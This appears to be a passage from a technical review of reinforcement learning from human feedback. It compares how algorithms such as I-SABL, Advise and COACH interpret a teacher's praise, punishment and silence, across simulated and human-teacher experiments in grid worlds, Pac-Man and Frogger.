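In one set of simulations, the agent faced 2 to 20 situations with two to four actions in each, and the trainer made mistakes 20% of the time. I-SABL and SABL did about equally well when the trainer was balanced, and I-SABL's advantage grew as the gap between μ⁺ and μ⁻ widened.

The other set used a sequential task, in which each move affects where the agent is next. The agent moved around a 15-by-15 grid containing 48 possible goals and two kinds of obstacle that the trainer might want it to avoid. Each goal could be paired with any of four combinations of obstacles to avoid, which made 192 possible tasks. Loftin and colleagues worked out the best policy for each task in advance, so the agent only had to identify which task the trainer had in mind. It could therefore learn something about every square on the grid from one message.

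The table gives the average number of steps before the agent identified the right policy, with the number of explicit responses it had received in brackets.

| Algorithm | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 (39) | 69 (54) | 76 (15) |
| SABL, assuming balanced | 47 (41) | 153 (71) | 191 (37) |
| SABL, assuming reward-focused | 67 (60) | 65 (51) | Usually failed |
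| SABL, assuming punishment-focused | 66 (58) | Usually failed | 51 (11) |

Ignoring the trainer's silence more than doubled the time needed to learn from a reward-focused or punishment-focused trainer, and interpreting silence as the opposite of what the trainer meant usually prevented the agent from learning. I-SABL did nearly as well as SABL did when given the trainer's strategy, except perhaps with the punishment-focused trainer, where the estimates are imprecise. I-SABL needed only 15 explicit responses from the punishment-focused trainer because that trainer is mostly silent when the agent is mostly right, and I-SABL correctly interpreted the silence as approval.

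The simulated trainer followed the model that both algorithms assume, so the results show only that I-SABL can recover a strategy when that model is correct. None of the simulations included a learner that reads feedback as numeric rewards, so they can't show whether reading it as categories works better.

### Does it work outside the cornfield?

The rat task is a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a situation and chooses an action, but its choice does not affect which situation comes next. The agent so cannot get stuck in the positive reward cycles that trapped TAMER agents with a high γ. Each rat also had exactly one correct response, which suits a model that divides actions into correct and incorrect. The human results therefore show that SABL can learn simple responses from people better than two basic numeric learners, but they do not show how the category and numeric readings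 compare when actions have later consequences.

A later test by a different group, *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020), supports the categorical reading on a similar task. Forty students taught a lamp with ten brightness levels how bright they wanted it for reading, watching videos and talking. I-SABL needed an average of 8.2 steps per activity, compared with 14.7 for a numeric learner that scored praise, punishment and silence as +1, −1 and 0. Some of that gap probably comes from exploration, since the numeric learner's method normally tries every option at least once. The students also had to press a "No Feedback" button to stay silent, so the experiment didn't include silence from people who had stopped paying attention.

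The algorithm that He and colleagues developed did better still, at 6.0 steps. It assumes that praise becomes gradually less likely as the lamp moves away from the preferred brightness, whereas I-SABL treats a setting one level too bright as just as wrong as one nine levels too bright. People often praise an action that is nearly right, especially if they can barely see the difference. The new algorithm also had the advantage of information about which brightness levels were adjacent. Still, the result suggests that a strict division into correct and incorrect can discard useful information.

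There is evidence that people can teach a SABL agent sequential tasks, but no comparison with an agent that reads feedback as numeric rewards. In *A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016), 60 people trained a virtual dog to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". As in the grid simulation, the agent chose among a set of possible tasks and followed the best policy for the most likely one. Because it does not try to maximize praise, a trainer who praises often cannot lead it to repeat a cycle of actions for more praise. But someone must define the possible tasks beforehand, and the agent must be able to plan a solution to each.

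The study compared agents that moved at different speeds. When an agent varied its speed, people gave explicit feedback on a larger share of its actions while it moved slowly. One participant said the slower pace gave them time to decide. Trainers evidently sometimes stay silent because they have run out of time, so an agent that learns what silence means at one speed could misinterpret it at another.

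*Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for a fixed list of policies and the strict division between correct and incorrect. In this version, the chance of praise rises smoothly with how much better an action is than the average of the actions available in that state. Fifty-eight people used it to teach navigation and farming tasks, but they gave demonstrations as well as feedback. In simulation, learning from feedback alone was so inefficient that the researchers did not pursue it. The study compared ways of learning how the environment works, so it does not show how much the categorical reading contributed.

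Even in the rat task, the meaning of silence sometimes changed. In about 15% of sessions in the first volunteer study, the participant's strategy changed between the first half and the second, most often from reward-focused to balanced. One participant began by rewarding every correct response, then rewarded only some of them at random as the dog improved. Silence after a correct action went from rare to common during that session, but I-SABL fits a single strategy to the whole history. In *Teaching is a Process* (2026), people describing how they would teach a robot also mentioned deliberately holding back, which the researchers interpret as a way to encourage independence or to check whether the robot has learned. Such silence is neither approval nor disapproval of the last action. Cederborg and colleagues tested the meaning of silence more directly, with people teaching an agent to play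 Pac-Man.

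## Advise against reward-based methods with a simulated teacher

Unlike SABL, Advise (the algorithm in *Policy Shaping*) ignores silence, and it assumes that each "right" or "wrong" refers to the action the agent has just taken. These simplifications mean the designer has to supply only one fact about the teacher, the consistency C. Advise also runs alongside an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, so the agent learns from the game's points and the teacher's labels at the same time. Griffith and colleagues compared it with three methods that turn the same labels into numbers, which varied how the labels were interpreted while keeping their format fixed.

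### From labels to a probability

Suppose a teacher has called an action "right" u times and "wrong" v times in the same state. If the action is correct, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C, so the chance of getting those labels is C^u × (1 − C)^v. If the action is incorrect, C and 1 − C swap places and the chance is C^v × (1 − C)^u. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule divides the chance for a correct action by the sum of the two chances. The result depends only on the difference Δ = u − v:

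P(correct) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Ten "right" labels and eight "wrong" ones therefore count the same as two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones.

This version judges each action separately, so a state can have several correct actions. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the teacher has only one in mind. A "right" for one action then counts against all the others, and a "wrong" counts in their favour, so the agent learns more from every label. The probability that action a is the correct one is proportional to

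C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of the other actions' Δs)

For any two actions, most terms cancel, so the odds between them are C/(1 − C) raised to the power of the difference between their Δs. The resulting probabilities form a policy, π_F, which picks each action with its probability of being correct given the labels.

### Adding the agent's own experience

The agent has a second policy, π_R, which it learns from the game's reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning (BQL), which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single estimate. The agent draws many samples from these distributions and counts how often each action comes out highest, which gives a rough probability that the action is the best one. Advise then multiplies the two policies and rescales the results to add up to 1:

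π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

Griffith and colleagues cite Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011), *Combining probabilities*, for this rule. It requires the two sources to be independent given the correct action, which is reasonable if the teacher's mistakes are unrelated to the game's reward.

The robot in its corner can go right or down. Based on its rewards so far, it estimates a 30% chance that going right is the better move. The teacher has approved of going right three times and objected to it once, and has objected to going down once. Δ is therefore 2 for going right and −1 for going down, a difference of 3.

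| | C = 0.8 | C = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| C/(1 − C) | 4 | 1.22 |
| Odds for going right, from the labels | 64 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Probability of going right, from the labels alone | 98% | 65% |
| Probability after multiplying by the robot's own policy | 96% | 44% |

If C is 0.8, the labels easily outweigh the robot's experience. If C is 0.55, the robot still slightly favours going down after the same labels, and the difference would have to reach 5 before it preferred going right.

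One of the paper's reviewers objected that multiplying the policies gives both equal weight, even if one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that the probabilities already reflect reliability. In the example, a policy based on doubtful labels gives every action nearly the same probability, so multiplying by it changes little. This works only if the agent also estimates its own uncertainty well. BQL tends to become certain too quickly, so the researchers had to tune an exploration setting by hand for each game.

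### Eight tests on two small games

The experiments used Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. In both games, the agent received +500 points for winning, −500 for losing and −1 for each step. In Pac-Man, it also received +10 for each pellet.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, which Knox and Stone had tested with TAMER. Action biasing uses feedback to adjust Q-values when choosing an action, control sharing uses it to take over some of the choices, and reward shaping uses it to change the reward. All three ran on top of BQL, as Advise did. They converted "right" to a reward of r and "wrong" to −r, and a second number, B, controlled how strongly the feedback influenced the agent. B rose by 1 with each label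 for an action and fell slowly otherwise. In the experiments, r was 100, except for reward shaping in Frogger, where it was 1.

The scores below measure the reward collected over 300 games, where 0 means the agent did no better than BQL without a teacher and 1 is the most reward possible. The published table appears to have the values of L and C for the rare and unreliable teachers the wrong way round, so the rows here follow the paper's text, which attributes the worst results to inconsistent feedback.

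| Teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Ideal | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Rare (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Rare | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Unreliable (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
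| Unreliable | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Moderate | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Advise scored highest in six of the eight tests. Action biasing scored higher in Frogger with the unreliable teacher, though the difference was well within the variation between runs. It had a larger lead in Pac-Man with the moderate teacher, where reward shaping also beat Advise. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gives the teacher too much influence, which in this case happened to steer the agent towards the goal. Najar and Chetouani report simply that Advise outperformed all three methods. In a shorter version of their paper, Griffith and colleagues are more cautious, saying that Advise performed similarly to the best existing methods but was more robust to noisy feedback.

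With the unreliable teacher, Advise was robust mostly in the sense that it avoided harm. It scored about 0 in both games, so the agent learned almost nothing from a teacher who commented on every move. The labels contained information, but learning from them takes a long time. When C is 0.55, correct labels outnumber incorrect ones by only one in every ten. An action needs a lead of seven correct labels to go from even odds to 80%, which takes about 70 labels on average for one action in one state.

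Rare but correct feedback was much more useful. With a tenth of the labels from the ideal teacher, Advise kept 27% of the gain from the full set in Pac-Man and 36% in Frogger. Most of the ideal teacher's labels only repeated what the agent had already learned. One reviewer wanted tests with feedback on fewer than 1% of actions, but the researchers reported no rate below 10%.

Control sharing collapsed because of its settings. The agent follows the teacher's preferred action with probability B, capped at 1. Each label raises B by 1, so a single label gives the teacher complete control over the choice in that state, and that control fades only slowly. This suits a flawless teacher, but when the teacher is wrong 45% of the time, the agent spends many of its games following bad advice.

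Reward shaping had a different problem, a version of the positive reward cycle in which the agent could get stuck in a loop when feedback was rare or inconsistent. In Frogger this happened whenever r was above 1, so the researchers used 1, a tiny bonus in a game where 500 points were at stake. In Pac-Man the agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the approaching ghost drove it away. Griffith and colleagues call the reward shaping results misleading for this reason.

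### Changing the reward, the board and the estimate of C

The next experiment tested action biasing in both games with r set to 0, 500 or 1000. In Pac-Man with the moderate teacher, 1000 produced faster learning than BQL alone. With the unreliable teacher, 1000 slowed learning dramatically, and the best setting was 0, which means ignoring the teacher. No single value suited both teachers, although r did not have to be exact with the moderate teacher, where 100, 500 and 1000 could all give good results.

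Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, found the same sensitivity in other methods. They tested Knox and Stone's four best methods in simulation, but not Advise. On cart pole, raising the reward for approval from 10 to 100 badly hurt reward shaping and Q augmentation, even though the simulated teacher made few mistakes.

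Griffith and colleagues then enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six grid with four cars and kept every setting the same. The larger game had 33,360 states, too many to label by hand, so the researchers ran BQL 500 times for 50,000 games each and took the highest-valued action in each state as correct. With a moderate teacher, Advise still learned faster than BQL alone, while the three rivals learned at about the same rate as BQL. BQL needs many more games to learn the larger board, so the teacher's influence on the rivals faded before it could help much, whereas in Advise that influence is not set to fade over time. The researchers say the rivals could recover their earlier advantage if someone found new settings by hand, so the test shows how much retuning they need rather than that they fail on larger tasks.

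Advise scales poorly to large tasks because it counts labels separately for every action in every state and doesn't apply a label from one state to similar states. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) note that it typically needs a lot of feedback before learning noticeably improves. They extended Advise to several simulated teachers and asked for labels only on the actions the agent was least sure about. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a virtual adult's blood glucose stayed in the healthy range 61% of the time during training without feedback, 80% with labels on randomly chosen actions and 89% with labels on uncertain ones. The study did not compare Advise with a reward-based method, so it shows only that policy labels can help outside small games.

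In their last test, Griffith and colleagues varied Advise's estimate of C. They used the moderate teacher, whose true C was 0.8, and set the estimate to 0.55, 0.8 or 1. With 0.55, the agent learned at about the same speed as BQL alone. With 1, it learned faster than with the correct value. The researchers still warn against overconfidence, especially when feedback is rare. If the teacher mistakenly rejects the correct move and the agent treats that label as nearly certain, it will avoid the move until further labels correct the error, which could take a long time if the teacher seldom gives feedback. The full paper recommends using the closest overestimate of C, while the shorter version recommends getting as close as possible to the true value.

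All three estimates were at least on the correct side of 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) later used a Pac-Man board of the same size, fixed the estimate at 0.8 and varied the simulated teacher's true C. A wrong estimate severely damaged performance. If the true C is 0.2, an agent using 0.8 treats mostly false labels as mostly correct, and more labels make it more confident in the wrong action.

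Yamagata and colleagues solved this by estimating C during learning. Their algorithm raises its estimate when the teacher's labels agree with the agent's current beliefs about which actions are best, and lowers it when they conflict. With eight teachers whose true C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, all the estimates settled on the correct values. A teacher with a C of 0.2 then became about as useful as one with 0.8. Erskine and colleagues also found that estimating C protected the agent from a wrong assumption about C, although an agent that had the correct value from the start did best.

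### Is a count of labels a value?

Griffith and colleagues argue that Advise works well because it does not convert feedback into a reward or a value. One reviewer disagreed, pointing out that subtracting the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones produces a value, Δ, for each action. Griffith and colleagues replied that Δ is a value only in that it helps estimate how likely an action is to be correct. Advise does not treat it as a utility or mix it with the Q-values inside the learning algorithm.

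The reviewer's point is stronger than it looks. Taking logarithms turns the product of the two policies into a sum, so Advise in effect gives each action a score of

ln π_R(a) + Δ(a) × ln[C/(1 − C)]

This resembles action biasing, which also adds a bonus for approved actions to a score learned from the game. The researchers told another reviewer that Advise is most similar in principle to methods like action biasing.

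The important difference is that action biasing measures its bonus in game points, while Advise measures it as evidence. With action biasing, someone has to decide how many points a "right" is worth. If a designer multiplied every reward in Pac-Man by 10, the same bonus would have a tenth of its former influence. In Advise, each label is worth 1.39 when C is 0.8 and 0.20 when C is 0.55, regardless of the game's rewards. That explains why the other methods needed different settings for different teachers and boards, while Advise needed only C. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction, classing policy shaping as guidance that acts on the policy and TAMER as a replacement for the reward.

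Advise also turns labels into numbers, so reading feedback as policy labels differs from reading it as rewards in what the numbers mean. The comparison with action biasing therefore mostly tests two ways of weighting labels when choosing an action. Of the three reward-based methods, only reward shaping gives the agent a reason to collect approval, and the loops make its results the hardest to interpret.

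### How fair was the comparison?

In the main tests, Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the true value of C but gave the rival methods no equivalent information. They argue that knowing C would not have told anyone how to set the rival methods' parameters. No formula converts C into a reward, but their own experiment with r shows that the best value of r depends on C. Someone who knew that the teacher had a C of 0.55 could have tried a few small rewards in simulation and avoided the worst results.

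The researchers tuned the rival methods only with the ideal teacher, choosing r from 1, 10, 100 and 1000, and then used the same settings for the other three teachers. They acknowledge that other values might have done better with less reliable or less frequent feedback. The scores of −0.33 and −2.87 therefore come from agents tuned for a flawless teacher. The tests with the ideal teacher are fairer in this respect, since every method had settings chosen for that teacher, and Advise clearly won both.

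The reward-based methods compared with Advise also differed from Knox and Stone's originals. Knox and Stone used a learned model that carried feedback over to similar states. Griffith and colleagues replaced it with a table that stores feedback for each action in each state. Advise also uses a table, so none of the methods could generalise feedback, but the reward-based methods lost an ability that would have been most useful when feedback was rare. Knox and Stone also capped the measure of recent training that set the teacher's influence. Griffith and colleagues describe no such cap for action biasing or reward shaping, so a teacher who commented on every move could have gained far more influence than the original design allowed.

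Simulations by Yu and colleagues suggest how much such details matter. On a Pac-Man board of the same size, with L at 1 and C at 0.55, control sharing and action biasing did better than Q-learning alone instead of collapsing, probably because this simulated teacher named a move instead of judging one. Naming the best of four moves 55% of the time is far better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time, whereas judging a move correctly 55% of the time is barely better than a coin toss.

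Cart pole has only two moves, so advice with a C of 0.5 really is random there. With random advice at every step, control sharing never settled on a policy, and the other three methods did far worse than Q-learning alone. An Advise agent with the correct C would have ignored the advice. These results, from a different research group using different settings, support the claim that the alternatives to Advise are vulnerable to a useless teacher.

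Another concern is that Griffith and colleagues altered the games to fit Advise's assumption that each state has one correct action. Pac-Man and Frogger often have several equally good ones, so the researchers subtracted 10 points for every optimal action except the one their teacher preferred. All the methods played the same altered games, so the penalty did not directly disadvantage the other methods. But it removed the situations in which Advise's assumption is false and made the teacher's preference correct by definition. The researchers told a reviewer that if a teacher approved of all the good actions, Advise would still come to favour them over the bad ones, only more slowly. They did not test this, and their answer does not cover a teacher who rejects good moves because they differ from the preferred one.

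Real teachers may also change what they approve of. A reviewer gave the example of a trainer teaching a rat to pull a chain, who first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues answered that the early labels would guide exploration, and that what the agent had learned from its own rewards would produce the right behaviour once the labels stopped. However, Advise never discards a label. Ten labels approving of standing beside the chain would keep their full weight until enough "wrong" labels, or enough approval for pulling, outweighed them. In the reward-based methods, the influence of feedback fades, which was a weakness on the large Frogger board but would be an advantage here.

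The simulated teacher's standard for correct actions never changed, and its errors were random. Cederborg and colleagues describe the 2013 experiments as a study of the theoretical limits of policy shaping. For their own tests with human teachers, they returned to the formula that judges each action separately and set C to 0.7.

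## Policy labels from 26 human teachers in Pac-Man

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise only with a simulated teacher designed to make random errors. Two years later, Cederborg and colleagues gave labels from 26 volunteers to a version of the same learner and compared them with labels from a new simulated teacher. The volunteers' labels turned out to be better than the simulated teacher's, although the researchers had expected them to be useful but worse.

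### One set of recordings for everyone

Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised judging moves on one recording. They then judged two five-minute recordings of games on two other boards (boards 2 and 3). The researchers had played these games, sometimes winning and sometimes dying. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move so the volunteer could press "c" for "correct action", "b" for "bad action", or nothing. At this stage, the researchers gave no instructions about what pressing nothing meant.

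Because the volunteers watched recordings, they all judged the same moves. If each had taught a live agent, some might have produced better labels only because their agent reached more instructive situations. The drawback is that the volunteers' presses didn't affect what they saw. They never watched Pac-Man improve, so they had no reason to raise their standards or stop praising a move it had already learned. The study therefore can't show how people's labels change as an agent learns.

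To build the simulated teacher, Cederborg and colleagues ran Q-learning until it found a policy that always won. This oracle then labelled the moves in the same recordings. A move was "correct" if it matched the winning policy and "bad" if it differed, but it got no label if Q-learning had never tried it in that state.

The learner combined Q-learning with the Advise formula that evaluates each action separately. With C set to 0.7 for every teacher, one "correct" raises the probability that a move is good from 50% to 70%, and one "bad" lowers it to 30%. If two moves are equally good according to the learner's own experience, and the teacher has approved one and rejected the other, the learner picks the approved one 70% of the time. The learner received all the labels before training began. The researchers tuned the Q-learning settings without using any teacher's labels, so the settings favoured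 neither the people nor the oracle.

### Why people taught better than the oracle

The table shows the average score over 1,000 games of learning, which Cederborg and colleagues use as their measure of label quality. The last two rows come from a second session with new instructions about silence.

| Teacher | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| 26 people, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
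| 13 people told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| 13 people told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

In the first session, the volunteers' labels raised the average by 36 points on board 2 and 59 points on board 3. The oracle's labels raised it by 18 points on each board.

The published 95% confidence intervals for the volunteers are about ±1 on board 2 and ±4 on board 3. These are too narrow because they were calculated as if all 780 learning runs were independent, when there were 30 runs for each of 26 people. If all the variation came from differences between people, the intervals would be about ±6 and ±22. The volunteers' leads over the oracle, 18 and 41 points, would still exceed these. But the researchers tested only one oracle, and Q-learning might have found a different winning policy that made a better or worse teacher.

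Cederborg and colleagues examined the oracle's labels and found that it had rejected moves that were part of a winning strategy because its own policy would have done something else. The robot on the three-by-three board could have the same problem. From the bottom left corner, six routes reach the dock in four moves, and up and right are equally good first moves. An oracle that has learned only the route up, up, right, right will label a first move to the right "bad", while a person who can see that the robot is heading for the dock will probably press "good".

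The oracle still helped because its labels were right in the most dangerous situations, where only one move would escape the ghost. Cederborg and colleagues do not describe a penalty like the one Griffith and colleagues had used to remove equally good moves from their games.

Using recordings may have made the oracle's narrow standard more harmful. When the researchers had taken a different route from the oracle's, it could label the recorded move bad but couldn't label its own choice good, because that move wasn't in the recording. The feedback then discouraged the learner from making a good move without indicating what to do instead.

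Cederborg and colleagues suggest that the people's tolerance of different strategies may explain the result. They did not test an oracle that approved every winning move, which would have been the most direct check. They also do not report how often the oracle gave no label. If it left many of the recorded moves unlabeled, the people may have done better partly because they gave more labels.

Yu and colleagues later found the same pattern with a live learner. Ten volunteers each trained agents five times on a small Pac-Man board, in runs of 30,000 games that took an hour or more. The people and the oracle both advised early in training, and the people's agents did better. The oracle seldom suggested moving towards the ghost, while people sometimes suggested it to reach food sooner. Yu and colleagues also attribute the difference to people accepting several winning strategies. That explanation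 is less straightforward in their system, because each piece of advice marked one move as right and all the others as wrong. A person could support a second strategy only by choosing a different move on another visit to the same state.

The system did not use Advise, so people can evidently outperform a narrow oracle even when the learner does not read their feedback as policy labels. The result with the 26 volunteers is therefore not evidence that the policy-label reading works better than the others. Cederborg and colleagues used one algorithm to compare teachers, and did not give the same presses to a learner that treats "correct" as a reward of +1. Their experiment shows that policy labels from ordinary people can speed up learning, but it did not test whether the same presses would have helped more or less as rewards.

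### What the volunteers meant by silence

The volunteers gave no feedback on about 30% of moves, even though Pac-Man waited for their response. Advise normally ignores silence, so a move that a volunteer watched without comment stays at 50%, the same as a move that never appeared in the recording.

After the first session, Cederborg and colleagues told the volunteers that the study was really about how Pac-Man should handle missing feedback. The researchers divided the volunteers into two groups of 13, matched as closely as possible on skill at the game, amount of feedback and amount of positive feedback. They told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had not made a mistake, and the other that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged the same two recordings again, mirrored left to right so the games looked new.

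Telling people that silence meant approval lowered the quality of their labels to about the level of the oracle's, while telling them that it meant disapproval made almost no difference. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the drop, because both groups were judging for the second time.

The researchers also gave the two groups different instructions about when to press the buttons. The silence-means-approval group was to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and "correct" only when sure it had made the best move. The other group was to press "correct" for any reasonably good move and "bad" only for a serious mistake. The first group may therefore have rejected many decent moves, much as the oracle did. A learner that ignores silence would also have missed much of this group's approval. The drop could have come from the stricter standard, the lost approval or both, so it does not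 show that people are bad at using silence to mean approval.

In a separate analysis, Cederborg and colleagues kept the presses from the first session fixed and changed only how the learner interpreted silence. This is the only part of the study that compares readings. Treating silence as approval improved performance, and the improvement on board 3 was significant. It worked better than treating silence as disapproval whichever instructions the volunteers had received, even for those told that silence would count as disapproval. However, the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes the study as showing that the agent must adjust its interpretation of silence to the instructions.

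One possible explanation is that people naturally use silence to mean approval, and instructions barely change this habit. But Cederborg and colleagues point out that the recorded moves were better than random ones. The researchers had won some of the recorded games, whereas an agent moving at random almost always dies. When they discarded the volunteers' labels and marked every recorded move "correct", the learner did significantly better than when they marked every move "bad". Treating silence as approval therefore encourages the learner to copy the researchers' play, whatever the volunteers meant by their silence.

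Suppose Pac-Man can move in four directions, the learner has no preference yet, and the recording shows him going left while the volunteer presses nothing. The learner will go left 25% of the time if it ignores the silence, 32% if it counts the silence as approval, and 17% if it counts it as disapproval. When the recorded player is competent, going left is usually sensible, so counting silence as approval helps. It could do harm when the recorded player is poor.

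This also complicates the comparison with the oracle. A volunteer who pressed "correct" after nearly every move, without judging any of them carefully, would still have given the learner a rough demonstration of decent play. Cederborg and colleagues do not give a score for labelling every move "correct", so it is unclear how much the volunteers' judgement added.

They recommend repeating the experiment in tasks with different proportions of good and bad moves. They also suggest that the best interpretation may vary between people. One teacher might stay silent when a move is acceptable but not the best, another when it is bad but not disastrous, and a third teacher's silence might mean nothing useful. I-SABL is already designed to learn such habits, but it has no category for a move that is merely acceptable.

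### When approving every good move slows learning

If the difference in Pac-Man arose because people approved of several winning strategies, a simulated teacher that does the same should also do better than one that approves of only one. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues tested this with four kinds of teacher in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*.

| Simulated teacher | How it gives feedback |
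|---|---|
| All-policy | Approves any optimal move and rejects the rest |
| Single-policy | Approves one optimal move in each state and rejects the rest, even if they are equally good |
| Single-path | Approves the moves along one optimal route and is silent away from it |
| Adaptive | Approves any optimal move at first, then increasingly favours the ones the agent has tried most |

The adaptive teacher praises an optimal move with probability e^(n − m), where n is how often the agent has tried that move in that state and m is how often it has tried its most frequent optimal move there. If the agent has gone up five times and right three times from a square where both are optimal, the teacher always praises going up but praises going right only about 14% of the time.

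All the teachers had a feedback likelihood of 0.3, and they approved only optimal moves. The learner again combined Q-learning with Advise, but it treated praise as stronger evidence than criticism. One "good" multiplied the odds that a move was optimal by 3.5, while one "bad" halved them.

The agents moved around grids in which reaching the goal earned 10 points and falling into a pit lost 10. Either event ended the game. One small grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one of them lined with pits. Sahni and colleagues ran 1,000 independent experiments and recorded when the average reward was no longer significantly below the best possible.

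Agents learned fastest from teachers that steered them along the safe route. But even agents whose single-policy teacher favoured the route beside the pits reached the optimal level after 109 games, compared with 177 for agents with the all-policy teacher, which approved both routes. Agents with the adaptive teacher came between the two.

The likely reason is that a teacher who favours one route gives the agent less to learn. At the fork, the teacher's labels send the agent the same way in most games, so it keeps practising the same moves. At a feedback likelihood of 0.3, an agent that makes 100 trips along one route receives about 30 labels in each square. If it splits those trips equally between two routes, it receives about 15 labels per square and has roughly twice as many squares to learn. It needs only one route to get the maximum score, so time on the other is wasted. In this grid,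 the benefit of concentrating on one route outweighed the harm of falling into more pits.

Sahni and colleagues then tried ten-by-ten grids in which 57 squares had two optimal moves each, giving 2⁵⁷ (about 144 quadrillion) optimal policies. In the version with pits, the teacher that favoured one safe path still did better than the all-policy teacher. A teacher that favoured a complete safe policy did better than both, because an inexperienced agent rarely stays on one exact path, and the single-path teacher can't help once the agent leaves it.

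In the large grid without pits, the all-policy teacher did slightly better than the others and the single-path teacher was the slowest. The grid had no dangerous area to steer the agent away from, so a teacher that could comment usefully on more moves had the advantage. The number of optimal policies therefore does not by itself determine which teacher is best.

When agents began each game in a random square of the large grid with pits, the ranking changed, and the all-policy and adaptive teachers did best. An agent that has learned only one route is poorly prepared to start elsewhere. The teacher that favoured the risky area at first did worse than the one that favoured the safe area, but overtook it after about 15 games. Its agents had fallen into more pits early on and had learned to cope when they started near them.

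Random moves had less effect. When Sahni and colleagues replaced 10% of the agent's chosen actions with random ones in the large grid without pits, the ranking of the teachers stayed much the same, although the single-path teacher became even slower. Random moves would matter most in a grid with pits, which this test left out. An agent walking beside a pit would sometimes slip into it, so the risky route would be worse than the safe one, and a teacher that approved both would be giving bad advice.

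The ghost in Pac-Man chooses its direction at random when it has a choice, so the agent can't rely on one fixed route and has to know what to do in many situations, as in the grid with random starts. This makes Cederborg and colleagues' explanation plausible for their game, even though approving every good move can slow learning elsewhere.

People do not always approve of every good strategy either. In a companion study, *Policy shaping in domains with multiple optimal policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016), people were asked about teaching an agent in a grid with a risky area. 60% preferred to discourage the agent from exploring that area, and 40% had no preference. The Pac-Man volunteers may likewise have done better than the oracle partly because they favoured strategies that were easier to learn. Sahni and colleagues raise this possibility and note that the experiment was not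 designed to separate it from the benefit of approving several strategies.

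## COACH and feedback that depends on the learner's current behaviour

People teaching a live agent adapt to it as it learns, which the volunteers who judged recordings of Pac-Man could not do. Live teachers also use the reward button for purposes its designers did not intend.

### Guidance and encouragement

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning, and participants could send it any reward between −1 and 1 with the mouse. Clicking on an object marked the reward as being about that object, but the algorithm did not use this information.

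Although the instructions described these rewards as feedback, 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it yet, so the researchers conclude that people were pointing out what to use next. Sophie's algorithm could only apply such a reward to past actions. TAMER, SABL and Advise also apply feedback this way, so they would misinterpret the reward too.

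On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Several said they thought Sophie would learn better that way. People may also have given up on punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

Thomaz and colleagues found that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although they had expected people to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. People said they had realised that their feedback was helping, even if Sophie didn't respond at once. Many also stopped sending rewards about particular objects after noticing that these had no special effect. The teachers were evidently learning about the learner, so it is risky to assume that a reward means the same thing throughout a session.

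### Incentive or message

A parent who gives a child a sweet for using the toilet may expect the child to do it again for another sweet, or may just be telling the child "that was right". Ho, Cushman and colleagues designed a task in which these two intentions call for different feedback (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, 2019).

A virtual dog had to cross a three-by-three grid from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right. The path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares were garden. Praising each correct step and scolding each wrong one makes clear which steps are right. But a dog that adds up praise can get into a positive reward cycle, in which it turns off the path just before the house, crosses the garden and starts again, collecting four praises and two scoldings on every lap. To motivate such a dog,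 a teacher would save most of the reward for the house.

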